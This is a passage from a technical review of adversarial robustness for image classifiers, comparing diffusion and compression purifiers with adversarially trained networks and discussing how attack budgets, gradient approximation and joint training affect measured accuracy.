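The image has 3,072 colour values, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The attack's budget of 8/255 is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half as wide. If the attack uses the whole budget on every value, each value therefore moves by 16/255, or 0.0627, and the total (L2) distance between the clean and attacked images is 0.0627 × √3,072, or 3.48.

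After 100 forward steps on the schedule Lee and Kim used, the purifier has multiplied both images by √α = 0.947 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − α) = 0.321. The distance between the two noisy images' averages, counted in standard deviations of the noise, is

d = √α · ‖δ‖₂ / √(1 − α) = 0.947 × 3.48 / 0.321 ≈ 10.3.

The same calculation for other budgets and for 200 steps gives:

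| Budget | d after 100 steps | d after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| 16/255 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| 32/255 | 41 | 19 |

At 8/255, the attack shifts each colour value by less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, too little to detect from a single noisy value. But the attack shifts all 3,072 values in a fixed pattern, while the noise on each value is independent of the rest. If the values are added up using the signs of that pattern, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of values, while the noise grows only in proportion to its square root. Someone who knew both the clean and the attacked image and received one noisy copy could tell which image it came from, with about one mistake in seven million.

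A classifier has no such knowledge, and the denoising may discard the pattern, so a purifier can still work. The noise alone just doesn't guarantee it. If the two noisy images had almost the same distribution, everything after that point would treat them almost alike. The chance of any given label could differ between them by at most

2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.1 that is four percentage points. For d = 10 it is practically 100, which rules out nothing. To bring d down to 0.1 after 100 steps, the attacker would have to stay below a tenth of one colour step.

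This is compatible with the theorem that noise shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked images. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) extends the theorem to repeated passes. For the pair of images above, the divergence is d²/2, which falls to about 53 after 100 steps and 12 after 200, still far from zero. The divergence between whole collections of images can be smaller, but an attacker works on one known image at a time.

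The table also shows that a purifier must add more noise to counter a larger budget. Noise masks an attack at 16/255 after 200 noising steps about as well as it masks one at 8/255 after 100. Masking an attack at 32/255 equally well takes about 320 steps, with noise of more than 100 colour levels on each value. Lee and Kim's robust accuracy was already falling by then, even at the easier budget of 8/255. A purifier can thus compensate for budgets up to 16/255 by adding noise, but probably not much further without losing the picture.

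### Purifiers tested above their usual budget

Attacking a diffusion purifier takes a lot of computation, so tests at large budgets are small. Purifiers that compress and reconstruct the image are faster and allow fuller tests. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked several on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. One of them, CRDR, has a realism setting that makes its output look more like a natural photograph, with plausible invented detail. The table gives accuracy in per cent under end-to-end PGD on 5,000 images.

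| Purifier | PGD steps | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 400 | 71.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 400 | 46.1 | 19.6 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 400 | 62.0 | 36.9 | 19.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 10 | 62.0 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 24.4 | 13.9 |

Realism helps at every budget, but almost no accuracy remains by 16/255. The number of steps also matters more as the budget grows. Going from 10 steps to 400 removes a fifth of CRDR's measured accuracy at 2/255 and nine tenths of it at 16/255. An evaluator who raises the budget without adding steps will therefore underestimate how much accuracy a purifier loses.

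Räber and colleagues also ran PGD, with ten steps by default, on eleven leading adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Their accuracy was 58–71% at 4/255, 39–51% at 8/255 and 14–25% at 16/255. After ten steps at 16/255, high-realism CRDR is almost as accurate as the weakest of these networks. A longer attack would probably widen the gap again, because it lowers CRDR's accuracy to 1.3%, while adversarially trained networks usually lose little from extra steps. The networks are also larger than the ResNet-50 used with CRDR, so some of their lead comes from the classifier.

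Among the eleven, MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest accuracy at 4/255 and 8/255 but the lowest at 16/255.

For diffusion purifiers on ImageNet, even 8/255 counts as a large budget, and Kang and colleagues describe it that way when they show examples of their attacked images. Räber and colleagues attacked Lee and Kim's purifier at this budget, shortening it to nine diffusion steps so that they could differentiate through all of it. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images that were classified correctly before the attack, and accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack. Allowing for the images the purifier gets wrong without any attack, they put overall accuracy at 19.9%. Lee and Kim had measured 42.15% for the full purifier at 4/255, with a weaker attack. The test by Räber and colleagues was small because each graphics processor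 got through only 16 images a day.

On CIFAR-10, the exact-gradient scores for diffusion purifiers from Du and colleagues and from Li and colleagues are for 8/255. Because a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, DiffPure's true accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed the roughly 42% measured at 8/255. This limit is above the 32% that the extended network of Shaeiri and colleagues keeps at 16/255, so it does not show which defence is more accurate there. The steep fall in the ImageNet purifiers' accuracy suggests that DiffPure would score well below 42% at 16/255, but a firm ranking would require an exact-gradient attack on both defences at that budget.

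### Random noise at 64/255

Räber and colleagues extended one test to a much larger budget. They trained a U-Net, a type of image-to-image network, to imitate Lee and Kim's purifier, and used it in BPDA on about 100 ImageNet images. At 8/255 the attack did not reduce accuracy, which was 68% before it and 69% after. At 64/255 it reduced accuracy from 63.8% to 12%, but random noise of the same size also reduced accuracy, from 61.3% to 27%.

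The second result probably occurs because the diffusion model, though trained to remove noise, removes only the amount specified by the purifier's settings, and the extra 64 colour steps exceed it. The purifier then passes on a damaged picture.

Räber and colleagues consider the two results comparable and conclude that the U-Net's gradients carried no usable signal. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because chance would not usually produce a gap of 15 points on 100 images. Still, most of the damage at 64/255 can be done without knowledge of the classifier or the purifier. A defence that fails on random noise at some budget is not robust at that budget, and searching for adversarial examples adds little.

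### Slow declines under preprocessor-blind attacks

Some published curves for preprocessing defences fall much more slowly. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place four small trained filters in front of an unchanged classifier and use one at random on each run. They train the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes it harder for an attacker to find one change that works against all four. On a vision transformer with 80.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet, PGD left these percentages:

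| Budget | Preprocessor-blind | Through the filters, 5 EOT samples | Through the filters, 20 EOT samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.1 | 74.6 | 60.8 |
| 4/255 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 38.6 |
| 8/255 | 68.3 | 37.5 | 18.5 |
| 16/255 | 63.0 | – | – |
| 20/255 | 58.6 | – | – |

Accuracy falls by only 8 points between 2/255 and 8/255 under the blind attack, but by 42 points when the attack goes through the filters and averages 20 samples. The larger budget probably helps the blind attack so little because it strengthens a pattern that fools the bare classifier but that the filters largely disrupt.

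Guesmi and Shafique describe the blind results as an upper bound on robustness. Their main comparison gives 56.7% for this network at 4/255, close to the five-sample figure here and 18 points above the 20-sample one. Even 20 samples may be too few, as accuracy at 8/255 was still falling between 10 and 20 samples. The defence has only four filters, so an attacker could average all four gradients exactly, with less computation than 20 random draws require.

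PixelDefend beat adversarial training by 25% to 6% accuracy at a budget of 16, but the attack was computed without the preprocessor. High-realism CRDR kept 52.7% accuracy at 16/255 under the same kind of attack, and 1.3% under a 400-step attack computed through the whole defence. Tests that leave out the preprocessor therefore favour preprocessing most at large budgets, where adversarially trained networks are weakest.

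### Why accuracy must approach zero

Large budgets also help check the attack. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a deer, and any classifier that can tell them apart will give the "wrong" answer. Measured accuracy should therefore approach zero as the budget grows. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist, and its results at small budgets are suspect too.

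Räber and colleagues ran this check on their compression purifiers. CRDR and JPEG passed. Hyperprior, a learned compressor without the realism of CRDR, did not:

| Attack on Hyperprior | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end PGD, 400 steps | 78.9 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, with a random vector as the gradient | 79.2 | 78.7 | 76.6 |
| Preprocessor-blind PGD | 48.8 | 27.2 | 7.0 |
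| BPDA with a trained U-Net | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even at 16/255, 400 steps of PGD barely reduced accuracy from its clean value of 79.2%. Replacing the gradient with random numbers made no difference, so the real gradient was useless to the attack. The preprocessor-blind attack, normally the weakest test, did far better, and an attack that used a U-Net in place of the compressor broke the defence completely. Testing only end-to-end PGD at 4/255 could therefore have given a robust accuracy of 79% for a defence whose actual figure is about 1%.

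The check also applies to adversarial training. Shaeiri and colleagues found that networks could apparently learn to resist attacks on MNIST at budgets of 0.5 and above, which is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every digit plain grey. The PGD attack used in training must have failed to find that solution, and they changed its settings for their evaluations.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Räber and colleagues argue that if a defence fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small ones probably reflects real robustness. Their own results show that accuracy under a short attack can still overstate robustness at small budgets. Ten steps of PGD reduce the accuracy of high-realism CRDR from 62% to 13.9% at 16/255, but the same attack at 4/255 leaves 36.1%, almost twice what 400 steps leave.

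The U-Net attack on Lee and Kim's purifier, a more extreme case, has no effect at 8/255 but lowers accuracy to 12% at 64/255, so it nearly passes the check. Random noise alone causes most of the drop at the larger budget. The check is informative only at budgets where random noise of the same size barely lowers accuracy.

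## Whether combining the two defences adds robustness

Under attacks computed through both parts, a purifier combined with an adversarially trained classifier has usually been no more robust than the classifier alone, and often less. The purifier is meant to remove most of the attacker's change and leave the classifier to tolerate the rest, and the combination does score very well when the attack ignores the purifier.

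### PixelDefend with an FGSM-trained classifier

Song and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of a ResNet trained on FGSM, the one-step attack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean | BIM, ε = 2 | BIM, ε = 8 | BIM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained classifier alone | 91 | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| FGSM-trained classifier with feature squeezing | 86 | 55 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary classifier with PixelDefend | 85–88 | 71 | 46 | 25 |
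| FGSM-trained classifier with PixelDefend | 86–88 | 81 | 69 | 56 |

At a budget of 16, accuracy is 0% with the adversarially trained classifier alone, 25% with PixelDefend alone and 56% with both. Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still contain some perturbation, which an adversarially trained network tolerates better. Their results for random noise of up to 16 colour steps fit this idea, as the FGSM-trained network was 84% accurate and the ordinary one 76%.

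The gain was much smaller on Fashion MNIST, where switching to the FGSM-trained classifier raised PixelDefend's accuracy from 83% to 85% at a budget of 8 and left it at 76% at a budget of 25. Song and colleagues gave no results for PixelDefend with their BIM-trained classifier, which was far more robust than the FGSM-trained one. All these attacks also targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier.

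### Tests that attack both parts

Athalye and colleagues attacked a combination of PixelDefend, which purifies inputs, and the PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues. They used BPDA to approximate gradients through PixelDefend. The combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training was less robust when combined with thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its designers devised an attack for it and used that attack for adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Under the BPDA attack, accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieves without any encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training,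 which did not make the network robust to a stronger one. A preprocessor that obstructs gradients can therefore undermine adversarial training as well as evaluation.

Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training were more robust together, but they relied on the adjoint method for their gradients. Lee and Kim repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used a purifier with only five denoising steps, few enough for the attack to differentiate through all of them. Accuracy under PGD with EOT, in per cent, was:

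| Classifier | No purifier | 100 noising steps | 200 noising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.3 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 69.0 | 58.2 | 53.0 |

The more robust classifier loses more accuracy, and at 200 steps the two classifiers are almost equal. A similar purifier in front of a smaller, ordinary classifier kept about 45% accuracy at 100 steps and 50% at 200. An adversarially trained classifier therefore improves a purifier that adds moderate noise, but the classifier does better without the purifier.

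Other purifiers follow the same pattern. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences that run an optimisation for each image they classify. Four of these put a purifier in front of an already robust classifier, and their designers had reported accuracies 3 to 13 points above those of the classifiers alone. In the retest at 8/255, one purifier made no difference, and the other three lowered accuracy by 1.0, 2.0 and 5.5 points. Classification also took 8 to 407 times as long. The only large gain in the study came from a purifier paired with a classifier that had no robustness of its own, which raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%.

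### How a robust classifier can flatter a purifier

Attacking only the classifier is especially misleading when the classifier is robust. Croce and colleagues show this with SODEF, a defence built around a differential equation. Its designers had run AutoAttack on a TRADES classifier and tested the resulting images on the same classifier with SODEF added. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and against TRADES it fails on more than half of the images, so most of the images they tested were clean. AutoAttack also stops as soon as it succeeds, so its successful images may only just cross the decision boundary, where a slight change to the network can restore the correct classification.

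Croce and colleagues instead kept raising the loss on every image and tested the final images. SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% that the TRADES classifier achieved alone. The same problem can affect any preprocessor in front of a robust classifier.

Two later reports of gains need similar caution. *LightPure* (2024), which presents a purifier fast enough for phones, reports a slight gain from adding adversarial training, but measured it in a gray-box setting, where the attacker has only partial knowledge of the defence. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports a larger gain, from 70.90% to 77.15%, for an adversarially trained classifier with 92.44% clean accuracy. Its test attack is one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack. Evaluations with the full AutoAttack have overstated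 the accuracy of diffusion purifiers by more than 15 points, so a six-point gain under one of its component attacks is weak evidence against the losses that Lee and Kim measured.

### Why a preprocessor can make a robust classifier worse

Zhou, Wang and colleagues call this loss the "robustness degradation effect" in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021). They studied three preprocessors, APE-G, HGD and NRP, all neural networks trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. The table shows the results of putting each in front of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacking both parts together. FWA was the more damaging of the two attacks shown.

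| Preprocessor | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | FWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 43.3 | 24.4 |
| APE-G | 82.5 | 27.4 | 14.2 |
| HGD | 82.6 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| NRP | 82.4 | 13.7 | 5.0 |

Clean accuracy barely changes, so a developer who tested only on unperturbed inputs would not notice the lost robustness. Accuracy under attack fell by similar amounts on classifiers from three other adversarial training methods. For TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.1% to between 16% and 19%.

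Zhou and colleagues propose two causes. One is that developers of such preprocessors usually compute the training attacks on the classifier alone, so the preprocessor is never trained on attacks that target it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-G and HGD on attacks computed through both the preprocessor and the classifier, accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of the bare classifier.

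The other cause is that the preprocessor is itself a fragile neural network. An attacker can make it add noise instead of removing it. In one experiment, the attacked images differed from the clean ones by an average of 7.51, measured by the sum of the changes, and preprocessing increased this to 18.68.

This matters because adversarial training protects only a limited region around each image. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere within ε of a clean image x. The pipeline with preprocessor g is then certain to be right if

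‖g(x + δ) − x‖∞ ≤ ε for every allowed change δ.

A preprocessor that does nothing meets this condition exactly. One that moves the image further from the clean original may produce a picture outside the region the classifier trained on. PixelDefend with a radius of 16 can turn a change of 8 colour steps into one of 24. Liu and Wei measured larger changes, of about 80 steps, after diffusion purification. The classifier may still label such pictures correctly, but its adversarial training gives little reason to expect it.

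### Training the preprocessor against attacks on the whole pipeline

If the preprocessor is the weak part, a developer can train it adversarially too. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) used this approach early on to test whether adversarially training one part of a system could match adversarially training the classifier. Zhou and colleagues' version, joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP), keeps an adversarially trained classifier fixed and updates only the preprocessor.

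For each clean image x, JATP first searches the budget for the attacked image x′ that most changes the pipeline's internal features. Using features instead of the label is meant to help the defence generalise to other attacks. The preprocessor then learns to minimise

L = L_adv + β · ‖P(x′) − x‖₂.

The second term keeps the output close to the clean picture, which helps the preprocessor work with other classifiers. The first term concerns the classifier's answer:

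L_adv = −log p_y − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k) + λ · D · (1 − q_y).

Here p_y is the probability the pipeline gives the true class on the attacked image, q_y is the same probability on the clean image, and D is the distance between the classifier's internal features for the two images. The first two parts raise the probability of the true class and lower that of the most probable wrong class. The last part reduces D, with more weight on images where q_y is low.

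JATP removes nearly all the damage but adds almost no robustness. With JATP in front of TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack is 43.25%, against 44.10% for TRADES alone. With JATP in front of the PGD-trained classifier in the table above, accuracy is 41.7% under PGD and 22.1% under FWA, both about two points lower than without a preprocessor. Zhou and colleagues also trained a preprocessor jointly with a classifier, then moved the preprocessor to other classifiers. On the same PGD-trained network, this gave 43.9% under PGD and 24.9% under FWA, half a point higher than without a preprocessor. All their test classifiers were already robust, so the results do not show how much JATP would protect an ordinary one.

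### A diffusion model that learns to remove the attack

Li and colleagues apply adversarial training to a diffusion purifier in front of an ordinary classifier. DiffPure's model learned only from clean images, so it treats any surviving perturbation as part of the picture. ADBM, short for adversarial diffusion bridge model, learns to remove the perturbation as well. One training step works as follows:

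1. Draw a noise level and Gaussian noise z for a clean image x, and hold both fixed for the whole step.
2. Find a harmful change δ of at most 8/255. To do this, denoise the attacked image in one go, pass the result to a fixed classifier, and use three steps of PGD to raise the classification loss.
3. Build the noisy image xₜ = √α · (x + w · δ) + √(1 − α) · z.
4. Update the denoising network n to reduce ‖z + √(α / (1 − α)) · w · δ − n(xₜ)‖².

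As before, α falls as the noise level rises. An ordinary diffusion model has the same objective with δ left out. The weight w sets how much of the attack is still in the image:

w = α_T · (1 − α) / (α · (1 − α_T)),

where α_T is the value at the highest noise level the purifier uses. There w is 1, so the network faces the whole attack, and w falls to 0 as the image becomes clean. On a standard schedule with 100 steps, about a quarter of the attack remains at the halfway point.

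Li and colleagues prove that if the training loss reached zero, ADBM would recover the clean image perfectly in one denoising step. No real model can reach zero, because it would have to work out the exact random noise from a single noisy image, so the experiments are better evidence. Under exact-gradient PGD on CIFAR-10, ADBM reached 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure 42.2%, but this lead depended on the details of step 2. When Li and colleagues attacked the diffusion loss instead of the classifier's, or let the noise or its level vary during the attack, ADBM's accuracy dropped to about 44%.

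ADBM trails adversarial training by 23 points on CIFAR-10 but by only about nine on Tiny-ImageNet, where its accuracy at 4/255 is 29.3%, compared with 38.4% for adversarial training. The results on the SVHN house-number dataset show both the method's weakness and its strength. All the networks in the table were trained only on L-infinity attacks, except DiffPure, which was not trained on any attacks.

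| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' adversarial training | 64.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| DiffPure | 39.7 | 46.1 | 63.3 |
| ADBM | 47.9 | 51.2 | 65.7 |

### Newer adversarially trained purifiers

Several later methods also train purifiers on attacks, but few of their scores can be compared. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) damages the image with a random transformation to disrupt any perturbation, then repairs it with a purifier fine-tuned using the true labels. According to Li and colleagues, AToP's own designers found it ineffective for diffusion models. Liu and colleagues' method, ADDT, fine-tunes diffusion models with guidance from a classifier, and they report 69.63% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16. In the same paper, DiffPure's accuracy varied by 13 points with the number of EOT samples, so ADDT's score is comparable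 with ADBM's 47.7% only if both face the same attack.

*DBLP* (2025) trains a purifier on L-infinity attacks with access to the classifier it will protect. On a larger dataset than CIFAR-10, it reports an average lead over earlier methods of 1.14 points under 100 steps of PGD but only 0.04 points under 200 steps.

*AMRM-Pure*, from July 2026, reports the clearest improvement on ADBM. Its best purifier keeps 55.9% accuracy on SVHN under 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples, eight points more than ADBM. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network is still eight points higher, at 64.0%.

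Stronger attacks may lower these purifier scores. *FlowPure* (2025), which proposes a different purifier, describes DiffHammer as the strongest current attack on diffusion purification. DiffHammer looks for the random denoising paths on which a purifier is most vulnerable. Li and colleagues used PGD with EOT instead, so ADBM's true accuracy could be lower than 47.7%.

### How much knowledge of the attack a hybrid needs

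*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* calls it unfair to compare purifiers with adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network has been trained on the same attack used in the test. That argument does not apply to a purifier combined with an adversarially trained classifier, or to a purifier that is itself trained on attacks, such as ADBM. ADBM's developer has to choose an attack, a norm, a budget and a classifier before training, just as in adversarial training.

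In practice, ADBM depends on these choices much less than an adversarially trained classifier does. Training on L-infinity attacks made it more robust than DiffPure under the other two norms as well. On ImageNet-100 it also did better than DiffPure against four different kinds of attack, including one that recolours the picture. Against that attack, ADBM kept 33.9% accuracy, DiffPure 30.1% and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 3.8%. However, the attacker in these tests did not know about the purifier.

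The choice of classifier also matters little. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with a WideResNet-70-16 and then used it with a WideResNet-28-10, where robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.1%, compared with 45.3% for a version trained for the smaller network and 42.4% for DiffPure. On a vision transformer, the corresponding figures were 28.9%, 30.9% and 25.0%, so the transferred purifier kept about two thirds of the gain over DiffPure.

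The effect of the budget is harder to judge. Li and colleagues trained ADBM on changes of up to 8/255 and ran their L-infinity tests at 8/255 or below. Adversarially trained classifiers lose accuracy quickly above their training budget, but these tests do not show whether ADBM does too.
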